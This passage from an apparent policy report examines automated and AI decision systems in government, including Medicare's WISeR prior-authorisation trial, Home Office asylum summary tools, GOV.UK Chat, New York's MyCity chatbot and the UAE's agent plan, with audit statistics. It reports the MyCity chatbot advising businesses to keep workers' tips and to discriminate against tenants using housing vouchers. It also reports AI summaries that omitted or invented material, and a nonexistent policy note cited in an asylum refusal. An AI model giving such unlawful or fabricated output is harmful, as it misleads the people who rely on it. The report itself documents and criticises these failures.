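HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. This was much closer to a proper pilot than the start of the 2025 rollout, because HMRC was looking for problems claimants were having and could have stopped before many people were affected.

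Under its limits of 50 and then 100 a week, HMRC would have opened fewer than 2,000 enquiries by 27 July, but Marks reports almost 4,100. It must have gone well above 100 a week before then, although it had closed only about 650 of the new cases. By September it had made the checks part of its normal operations.

Marks compares the results favourably with the first rollout because almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, against 39% before. But the total used to calculate the 39% includes everyone whom the payroll check cleared after a suspension, and the new process does not count such people. Without them, the first rollout's share was about 51%. So there is no sign yet that, apart from the payroll check, HMRC has become better at choosing whom to contact, and the 3,450 open cases could raise or lower the new figure. The clear improvements are that HMRC rarely contacts people with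 a recent British payslip, and that the others keep receiving their payments while they look for their tickets.

HMRC now expects to save less than the roughly £350 million it forecast in 2024. To make up part of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to search further back in time, as it did by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences from before the claim began and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same journey.

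The checks are meant to reduce losses from fraud and error in Child Benefit, but these losses have not yet changed. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026), published in November, still puts them at £270 million a year. Marks expects the checks to start reducing them in the accounts for 2027–28.

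## Medicare's six-state trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation

Since 1 January 2026 the US government has been testing AI-assisted prior authorisation for certain Medicare treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Wrongly delaying an operation can leave a patient in pain for weeks, and an insurer cannot undo that harm in the way HMRC could repay the Child Benefit it had wrongly withheld.

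The trial applies to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are at least 65 or have a disability. Doctors treating its patients could usually provide care first and bill afterwards. Under prior authorisation, the doctor asks before treatment whether the insurer will pay. Private insurers routinely use it, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, calls its trial the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model and plans to run it for six years.

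In its first year the model covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS had good reason to look at skin substitutes. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites estimates by KFF, a health research organisation, that Medicare spent $10.3 billion on them in 2024. The average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

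### What the software and the clinicians decide

In each state, a single technology company reviews the requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last updated May 2026) sets out the process. The company compares the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor may also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid.

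CMS encourages the companies to use AI, including machine learning, but little is publicly known about how their programs work. Under WISeR, a clinician must review a request before the company refuses it on medical grounds, so the software provides decision support with a human in the loop. CMS does not require this review for approvals, which allows automated decision-making.

Cohere Health, the company handling Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. But its clinicians would know that the software had not approved any of the cases they received. DWP avoids giving its reviewers this kind of hint by mixing random cases into their work.

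After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is much harder, because she must first treat the patient without approval, submit the claim and have Medicare deny it. If she will not take that risk, the patient cannot appeal.

### How a refusal earns money

CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. It takes Medicare's average spending on the treatment in the area and reduces it to account for the share of claims that its ordinary contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company receives 25% of the remainder, and CMS cuts this payment by 5% or 10% if the company scores poorly on quality. By contrast, CMS pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to a decision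 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reproduced on congress.wiki (2026).

If a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 4%, the company would earn $480 for a refusal with a good quality score and $432 with the worst score. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, 100 of which do not meet the coverage rules. A careful company would refuse only those 100, while a harsh one would also refuse 100 valid requests. Doctors would resubmit 70 of the valid requests and win approval, but give up on the other 30.

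| | Careful company | Harsh company |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid requests refused | 100 | 100 |
| Valid requests refused | 0 | 100 |
| Valid requests approved after resubmission | 0 | 70 |
| Refusals that earn a payment | 100 | 130 |
| Payment for each | $480 | $432 |
| Total | $48,000 | $56,160 |

The harsh company earns 17% more, even with the worst possible quality score. It also has to review 70 resubmissions at its own expense, which would cancel the gain if each review cost more than about $117. The incentive to be harsh therefore depends largely on how many doctors and patients give up instead of resubmitting.

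CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against wrongful refusals. CMS requires a clinician's review and audits decisions. It pays the company only once per patient for a given service, however many times the company refuses it, and the company loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold money or remove the company from the model.

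Critics say these safeguards are too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, points out that the quality deductions are small. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that the records also contain a warning from CMS's own actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that others doubt busy clinicians will overrule the software.

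Losing the payment after a successful appeal is a real penalty, but it does nothing for the 30 patients in the example who gave up. The threat of removal would deter companies much more, if they believed CMS would carry it out during a trial with only one reviewer per state.

The clinicians' workload could be manageable. CMS records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If the refusals were evenly split and each took 20 minutes to review, each company would have needed about eight full-time clinicians. CMS could check how many clinicians there were and how long they spent on each case. But the companies employing them earn money when they refuse requests, which conflicts with the condition that a reviewer should have fitting intentions.

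### A rushed start

CMS announced the model in June 2025 and launched it six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test the whole process with doctors. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

This would have been a good safe default if approvals had reached doctors promptly, but each request needs a tracking number from the ordinary Medicare contractor. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one respondent reported waiting more than a month and a half for a number while patients' operations were cancelled.

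Doctors were also supposed to be able to submit requests through the companies' own websites. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* told doctors whose company had no working site to use the ordinary contractor, and warned that this could take longer than 72 hours. It would have been safer to suspend the requirement in each state until the company's site worked.

CMS noticed problems quickly. Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026.

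| Company and state | Problem raised by CMS | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Website still not working after a deadline extension | No written reply released |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and said it had met deadlines since 28 February |
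| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and a questionable pattern of refusals | No written reply released |

CMS sent the first letters within weeks of the launch, so it detected problems much sooner than Michigan or Australia did. Fixing them took longer. About six months into the trial, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan because the company was still missing the time limits, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

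### Approvals, refusals and waiting times

The available official figures are patchy, and many became public only through EFF's lawsuit. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* puts the approval rate of a Washington contractor, evidently Virtix, at 47%. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. A summary by AASM, a medical society for sleep specialists, says the figure later reached 84%, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage.

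If the 84% refers to the same requests after resubmission, the company reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. Some of those 22 may not have been mistakes, because a company may refuse a request with incomplete paperwork and approve it when the missing document arrives. But the patients still had to wait for treatment they were entitled to.

Approval rates will be harder to interpret from the second half of 2026. Starting in July, CMS's guide allows doctors to be exempt from review if they have made at least ten requests and the company approved at least 90% of them. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork but also removes many easy approvals from the figures, so the approval rate could fall even if the companies became no stricter.

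CMS's records show that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days and that two companies missed the 72-hour limit for many requests in January. In April, 16 hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The association has an interest in the result because its members earn money from these procedures, and 16 hospitals in the state with the most criticised company are not a representative sample. However, the long waits they reported are consistent with CMS's own complaints about Virtix.

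### Fewer treatments

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the first independent estimate of the model's effect, which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They compared how use of the covered services changed in the six states and in the rest of the country, using data from two years before the launch to six months after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other covered services by 19.5%. They found no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that the model caused the fall.

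Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the study. One author disclosed ties to Arnold Ventures, and the other to a health insurer.

Part of the fall could also reflect treatments that were delayed rather than refused. If every treatment were delayed by four weeks, those due in the last four weeks of June would drop out of the six-month figures, reducing them by about 15% (four weeks out of 26) even if every patient was eventually treated. Most delays were probably shorter, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Monthly figures would help distinguish the two, because delays alone would reduce treatments only at the start of the year, whereas refusals would keep them down.

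Even if all the missing treatments were unnecessary, the savings may not justify the reviews. Skin substitutes account for 83% of national spending on the covered services. Much of that spending comes from high prices, which Medicare could try to lower without delaying injections for people with back pain.

### Attempts to stop the model

In May 2026 GAO found that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. GAO also concluded that the notice effectively gave the companies authority to decide certain claims, which is hard to reconcile with CMS's description of the companies as applying existing rules. The model continued despite these findings.

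Opponents then tried to stop WISeR through Congress. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the programme, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December, when opponents will have another chance to stop it. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* explains that EFF's lawsuit cannot end the programme because the group asked only for records.

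### WISeR as a trial

The model has an end date and a comparison group, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked. CMS said it chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). But each state has only one company, so if approvals in Washington stay low, it will be hard to tell whether Virtix is too strict or Washington's doctors request more treatment that does not meet the rules. CMS could have tested this by randomly assigning requests in the same state to two companies.

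The trial also started on a very large scale. The 20,000 refusals by two companies in three months were almost five times the number of matches in HMRC's whole Child Benefit pilot. CMS already had years of claims, so the companies could have done a shadow run on them, with clinicians checking the results, before any patient had to wait. Starting in one state would have exposed many of the problems with letters and tracking numbers.

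The records that EFF lists include contracts for evaluating and monitoring the model, so CMS has commissioned an evaluation. Its usefulness will depend on what the evaluators measure. Spending and response times are easy to count, but they do not show whether the refused patients needed treatment. To find that out, doctors with no financial interest could re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals, and contact patients whose doctors never resubmitted the request. CMS's audits cover only part of this, because they check whether decisions followed the coverage rules.

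CMS can stop a company that performs badly, but its guide sets no level of delay or wrongful refusals at which reviews must pause. Without such a rule, when Ohio's review website was down, doctors there still had to request approval or risk not being paid.

Waiting for these decisions can harm patients. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a narrowed spinal canal, could barely walk 100 yards when the reviewer refused part of his treatment, according to Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain*. A later approval would not make up for the months he spent unable to walk further. CMS can fairly reply that unnecessary operations can't be undone either, and that some injure people. This is a good argument for checking operations in advance, but only if the checks are quick and accurate.

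In a planning document from June 2025, CMS considered expanding the model in later years to more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Even a decision within the three-day limit would come too late for some patients who need these services.

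## Language models and agents in government: three ways of launching

The software in the earlier cases produced a score, a match or a sum, whereas a language model produces text. An agent, which is usually a language model connected to other software, carries out a series of actions, such as looking up a record, filling in a form and sending a letter. All the systems in this section are AI in the narrow sense.

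### Why text and actions are harder to check

In Allegheny County, a wrong score often clashed with what the caller had said, but an invented sentence in a summary usually sounds as plausible as the true ones around it. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee counts at least 38 decisions by British courts and tribunals that involved invented material such as fake cases. Lawyers were responsible in ten of them, although they are trained to check sources.

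Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than invented statements. A reader who doubts a statement can check it against the transcript. But if the summary leaves out a threat that an asylum seeker described on page 31 of her interview, the reader has to read the whole transcript to find out, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same document can produce a different summary each time. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, wrote his own instructions for summarising an asylum interview and ran them 100 times to show how the result changed. He did not use the government's instructions, so the official summaries may vary more or less than his. An authority that uses such a tool has to keep the summary an official read, because running the tool again may produce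 a different one.

With agents, mistakes also accumulate across steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. If each step is right 95% of the time, that falls to 36%. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their own errors, so these figures are only illustrative. An official who had to approve every step would have to give 20 approvals per case and would probably soon stop reading what she approved. If she only monitors the agent, it may cancel a payment before she looks.

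### The Home Office's asylum pilot

Home Office officials decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department has two decision-support tools for this work, both of which use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One summarises the transcript, and the other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country by searching the department's policy notes.

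The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which some officials used a tool and others worked without it.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
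| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The department chose offices that were available rather than representative, and officials recorded their own times. The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that officials took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. This was a responsible way to run a pilot on real asylum claims, but officials saw only summaries that had passed the check. The evaluation found similar decision quality with and without the tool, in a sample of unstated size. It could not show whether officials would notice a wrong summary, or how one would affect their decisions.

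The evaluators looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 officials, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people with automation bias would probably say the same. Some users were cautious. Of the 26 who answered the survey, 23% (apparently six people) said they were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Several wanted references to the relevant place in the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple. References would make false statements quicker to check but would not reveal omissions.

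For the policy search tool, 79% of the 39 people who answered were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, but only 54% said they would continue to use it.

The pilot was too small to test for different effects on all groups of applicants. It also did not establish whether the tools saved money. If a specialist needed 72 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, checking every summary would take three times as much time as the tool saved. The summaries therefore save staff time overall only if the department checks them much less thoroughly than this.

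### What the Home Office deployed

The policy search tool went to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2026). The evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring from the early stages of a rollout, but Norris said the arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out".

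He also said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to check the AI's text against the original. Both statements can be true, but neither explains how officials save the 23 minutes. An official could safely save time by using the summary to recall a transcript she has already read. If she instead reads the transcript less closely, she is less likely to notice what the summary omits.

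Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions. The group investigated the tools for six months, using ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

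It is unclear what counted as a failure or how the two stages relate. The failure rate was 15% of the sample if the second stage rechecked and overruled the first, or 37% if it found 30 additional failures. Even the lower figure is above the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have applied a stricter standard.

Open Rights Group stresses that the sample covered only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, but a random sample of 203 can still measure a failure rate of 22% to within about six percentage points. The larger problem is that nearly all the summaries outside the sample reached officials without the inspection that every summary had in the pilot. If the estimate of 70,000 is right, a failure rate of 15% would mean more than 10,000 faulty summaries in four months. HMRC had also dropped a check from its Child Benefit process between the pilot and the rollout.

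The policy search tool has even less oversight. Norris reported in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended. Open Rights Group also found that decisions per month had fallen by about 42% from the year before and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures give no sign of the promised efficiency, but they do not show that the tools slowed the work, since staffing or the mix of cases could explain both changes.

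Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the department does not tell them that it used AI. The person most likely to notice a missing fact therefore cannot check the summary. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned concluded in March 2026 that the tools were probably unlawful, partly for this reason, but the opinion is not a court ruling.

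Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* describes a case in which an official and a judge both accepted a document that neither could have read. The Home Office refused a woman's asylum claim by citing a country policy note, and a judge relied on the note when rejecting her appeal. At a second appeal, in July 2026, another judge concluded that the note seemed never to have existed. The false citation does not prove that a program invented the note, or which program did.

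The chief inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for information and may investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained officials make the decisions, that it monitors the tools regularly and that it will publish updated evaluations. Both tools were still in use in October 2026.

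### GOV.UK Chat: three years of tests

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about British government services. It makes no official decisions, but people act on its answers, and no official reads them first. The program searches published government guidance for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. This method, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls retrieval-augmented generation, should make the model less likely to invent information.

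The Government Digital Service, the team behind the government's website, increased the number of users in stages.

| Stage | Users | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, published January 2024 | 1,000 invited | 70% found answers useful and 65% were satisfied, but accuracy was too low | Improve it before wider use |
| Two public pilots, reported March 2026 | More than 10,000, with 26,000 questions | Better accuracy and user ratings | Open it to all users of the GOV.UK app |
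| Launch, May 2026 | 563,000 registered app users, who can opt in | The service is live | Keep extending access |

Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports the results of the first experiment. The 70% in the user ratings is weak evidence of quality, because someone who asks about a tax rule usually cannot tell whether the answer is right. The team was therefore correct to hold the tool back despite the good ratings. Later tests included one with small businesses, which ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* described as a possible step towards use across the whole website.

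The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, in the later pilots, the team measured accuracy separately from user trust and also measured reliability, speed and safety. Answers that failed the accuracy measure were often partly correct. Public Sector Network describes one that left out a threshold and did not ask for the information needed to apply it. Similarly, a chatbot could tell a shopkeeper that businesses must charge VAT without mentioning that firms with low turnover need not register for it. The answer might be taken word for word from official guidance and include a link to it, but the link would help only if she followed it.

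Even a low error rate can affect many people after a launch. Users in the pilots asked an average of 2.6 questions. If a tenth of the app's registered users did the same, they would ask about 146,000 questions, and an error rate of 5% would produce about 7,300 faulty answers. Both the tenth and the 5% are assumptions.

The underlying model has also changed since the first experiment, which used the technology behind ChatGPT. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the launched version uses Anthropic's Claude. Accuracy measured with one model does not apply to another, so each replacement has to be tested separately.

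### MyCity: unlawful advice that stayed online

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to advise businesses. In 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it with ordinary questions. As VICE recounts, it told business owners they could take their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal.

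New York City was still running its chatbot in April 2024, The Markup (2024) reports. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that the city could not lose people's trust "even one time", after mentioning an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds (The Markup, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep the city's chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

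Complaints were unlikely to expose such errors. A restaurant owner who wrongly keeps her waiters' tips after reading the chatbot's answer has no reason to complain, and the waiters do not know that she asked it. The waiters also receive no decision they could appeal, unlike someone refused a benefit.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years, until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, needed to close a budget gap. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and said that it cost about half a million dollars, though he acknowledged that this would do little for a $12 billion gap. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 (The Markup, 2026). The city has since discontinued the chatbot, but it could have done so as soon as the reporters published their findings, since businesses could still have consulted the city's published guidance.

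### The UAE's plan for agents

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office, an official source, describes systems that act autonomously and proactively. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time". A permit refusal by such an agent would be automated decision-making.

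The scope is hard to determine because a target of half of all services counts each service equally. A ministry could contribute to it by automating appointment bookings or, at far greater risk, the cancellation of residence permits. Ministries also have a reason to hurry, because the government will assess them on how quickly they adopt AI, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026).

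In May the cabinet approved a list of first-phase services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. In August more than 100 officials met to start a "strategic workstream" with seven governance pillars, under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). That principle improves on the first announcement, which Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* summarised as action "without human intervention". The two statements will be hard to reconcile until the government specifies which actions need an official's approval and who can stop an agent.

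Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a long chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace. They also expect that people will have to prove their innocence to a machine. Their examples include Arkansas and Idaho, where they say algorithms replaced nurses' assessments of home care and cut some disabled people's care by 20–50% before courts intervened.

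None of their examples involved agents, and modern agents may avoid some of those systems' crude errors. But the objections about scale and the burden of proof apply to any type of software. Robodebt, which they cite, used a simple formula that was much easier to trace than an agent's chain of actions would be. Their criticism of speed as a measure is also strong, because a ministry can adopt agents quickly whether or not the agents make good decisions.

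The government can reply that it is introducing the agents in phases and that many services, such as licence renewals, are routine enough to benefit from faster handling. The evidence of progress so far consists of approvals, training plans and workshops. In *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, Al Hammadi describes officials still building the data and technology infrastructure. This is normal a few months into such a project, but it leaves less than two years to find out how the agents fail in practice.

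### Who checks, how errors surface and what can be undone

| | Who checks the output | How errors come to light | What the authority can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum tools | The official deciding the claim, with some sampling | Sampling, outside investigation and possibly appeals | A refusal, if it discovers the error before removing the person |
| GOV.UK Chat | The user, after staff tested it | Pilots and continued testing | Future answers, but not what users have already done |
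| MyCity | The user | Journalists' tests | The same |
| UAE plan | Officials, in ways not yet specified | No live results yet | Depends on the service |

The asylum official is the best placed of these checkers, because she has the transcript and knows what a claim depends on. Someone who asks a chatbot about housing law has neither advantage. The Home Office could therefore make good use of its officials by giving them time to read the transcript and asking them to form a view before opening the summary. A public chatbot needs more testing before launch because nobody equally qualified reads its answers afterwards.

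The harm from a mistake does not depend on how independently the software acts. Software that only writes summaries takes no action itself, but an official who relies on a wrong summary may refuse someone who then faces danger at home. If an agent books the wrong appointment without permission, the authority can book another.

An agent's action is harder to reverse once other organisations have responded to it. Suppose an agent misreads an employer's filing and cancels a worker's residence permit. His employer may dismiss him and his bank may close his account the same week. The ministry can restore the permit in seconds once it finds the error, but it cannot give him back his job. It would be safer for the agent to prepare the cancellation and leave the permit valid until an official has read the filing and heard from the worker.

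## How failures can be detected and contained

In most of these cases, someone warned the authority early, but the software kept running for months or years. The table also includes South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, a monthly payment for working-age adults with little or no income.

| Case | First warning | Who raised it | Detection delay | People affected | Default while in doubt | How it stopped |
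|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (fixed rules) | 2014 | Government lawyers | More than 4 years | About 433,000 | The debt stood | Legal advice and a court ruling, 2019 |
| MiDAS, Michigan (fixed rules) | April 2014 | A judge | 22 months | About 44,000 findings reversed | The fraud finding stood | The agency switched off automatic findings, 2015 |
| Dutch childcare benefits (partly machine-learned) | 2014 | Parents and a lawyer | About 5 years | More than 40,000 recognised victims | Payments stopped | Pressure from parliament and the press, 2019 |
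| Smart Check, Amsterdam (machine-learned) | March 2022 | The Participation Council | A few months | 408 flagged | The application waited for any investigation | The city ended the pilot, 2023 |
| Child Benefit, UK (data matching) | September 2025 | Claimants, by phone | 2.5 months | About 14,400 entitled families | Payments stopped | HMRC paused new enquiries, 2025 |
| WISeR, US (some AI) | December 2025 | One of the companies | Weeks | Unknown | Treatment waited, or the doctor risked not being paid | Still running |
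| SRD grant, South Africa (data matching) | October 2021 | Researchers | At least 3 years | Up to 4.5 million, by a 2021 estimate | No payment | Still running during an appeal |

The people who gave the first warnings mostly had no power to stop the software. The Michigan judge, for example, could throw out one fraud finding but not the rule behind it. The type of software made little difference to the delay. It lasted years both with Robodebt's simple arithmetic and in the Dutch affair, where a learned model played a part.

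What the authority measured mattered more. Robodebt's false debts and HMRC's wrongful suspensions both looked like savings at first. In nearly every case, the affected person went without money until the doubt was resolved, so the authority lost little by being slow.

Agencies have also carried on after recognising a fault. HMRC opened more Child Benefit enquiries in the week after it saw the problem than in any other week, and Medicare's reviews continue even though the agency has complained to four of its six contractors. An authority therefore needs separate arrangements for finding faults and for limiting the harm they cause until they are fixed.

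### Why agencies cancel systems

A few well-documented scandals cannot show how such systems usually end. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The list covers any software that helps or replaces human decisions, so it includes decision support and software that follows fixed rules as well as AI.

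Of the 61 cancellations, 31 came after agencies had put the system into use, nine after a pilot or test, and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use. Most cases had several causes. The most common was doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 cancellations. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical reporting to 24, legal action to 19, and government concerns about privacy, bias or fairness to 13.

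Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after launch, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. These figures probably overstate the influence of publicity, because the researchers found their cases through experts, news reports and public documents. An agency that quietly dropped a disappointing tool would rarely appear in them. The list also leaves out bad systems that are still running, so readers cannot tell from it how often protests or lawsuits succeed.

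The researchers gathered their cases in 2020, and events since then have been mixed. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of the city's own measurements. New York kept its MyCity chatbot for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors. Publicity can evidently expose a fault without ending it, particularly if nobody inside the authority is responsible for deciding what to do next.

### How many cases to audit

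The most dependable way to find errors is to check randomly drawn cases against original documents, including some that the software flagged and some that it did not. In the hypothetical system introduced earlier, two thirds of the flags were wrong, so an auditor who checked three flagged cases would have a 96% chance of finding a wrong flag. Only about 0.65% of the claims the system passed were incorrect, so she would need to check about 460 of them for a similar chance of finding an error.

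If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, each checked decision has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. The probability that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True error rate | Chance of finding an error in 60 cases | Chance in 300 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% | 59 |
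| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | about 3,000 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free cases needed to show that an error rate is below a given level is three divided by that level. Sixty clean files are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but little evidence that it is below 1%. An error rate of 1% would affect a thousand people in a caseload of 100,000.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only half, a 1% error rate will look like 0.5% to her, and she needs to check about 600 cases. If she applies the same mistaken rule as the software, as Michigan's examiners did, she will miss the resulting errors however many cases she checks.

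A sample of the whole caseload can also miss a fault that affects one group. In the first Child Benefit rollout, 300 random cases would have included only about ten from Northern Ireland. The authority should draw separate samples for groups it has reason to worry about and compare their error rates. Even then, it will find only the differences it checks for. Amsterdam, for example, had not checked how its model treated applicants with children.

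### Complaints, staff reports and changes in the data

Complaints cost little to collect and can arrive quickly, but only from people who know something went wrong and have the energy to say so. The authority should count them separately for each system, as a share of the cases that system handles. HMRC's complaint figures hid the problem because they covered all of Child Benefit, but the calls about the checks revealed it.

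Staff can report a fault before any claimant understands it, unless software has replaced them all. But each sees only a small part of the caseload, and managers may not want to hear from them, as under Robodebt. A useful arrangement would let staff report directly to whoever can pause the system, and would require that person to answer in writing within, say, five working days.

Software can also monitor its inputs for drift, a change in the data it receives. In Allegheny County, a sudden rise in the share of parents with no earlier referrals might have revealed the faulty database queries. The choice of measure matters. When HMRC's search period grew to five years, an alarm on journey dates would have gone off at once, but one on the match rate would not have.

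Monitoring for drift cannot detect a fault present from the start, such as Robodebt's income averaging, or a change in the law. When Australia's Parliament changed "must cancel" to "may cancel", the data stayed the same but the software's decisions became unlawful.

### Why appeals understate error

Suppose an authority refuses 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. As in Michigan, 7% of those wrongly refused appeal (140 people), as do 2% of the others (160 people). If the tribunal decides every case correctly, it reverses 140 refusals, or 1.4% of the total, although 20% were wrong.

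The 140 successful appeals are also 47% of all appeals, which is far above the true error rate because people with strong cases appeal more often. Neither percentage measures accuracy, but a change in either can still be a useful warning. Agencies should suspend a system with a very high reversal rate, like the 92% in Michigan, while they find out why.

A low reversal rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the refusals are right or that the tribunal cannot see why they are wrong. If the tribunal in the example rejected 99% of the 300 appeals, three people would win, and the apparent error rate would fall to 0.03%.

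### South Africa: appeals that repeat the error

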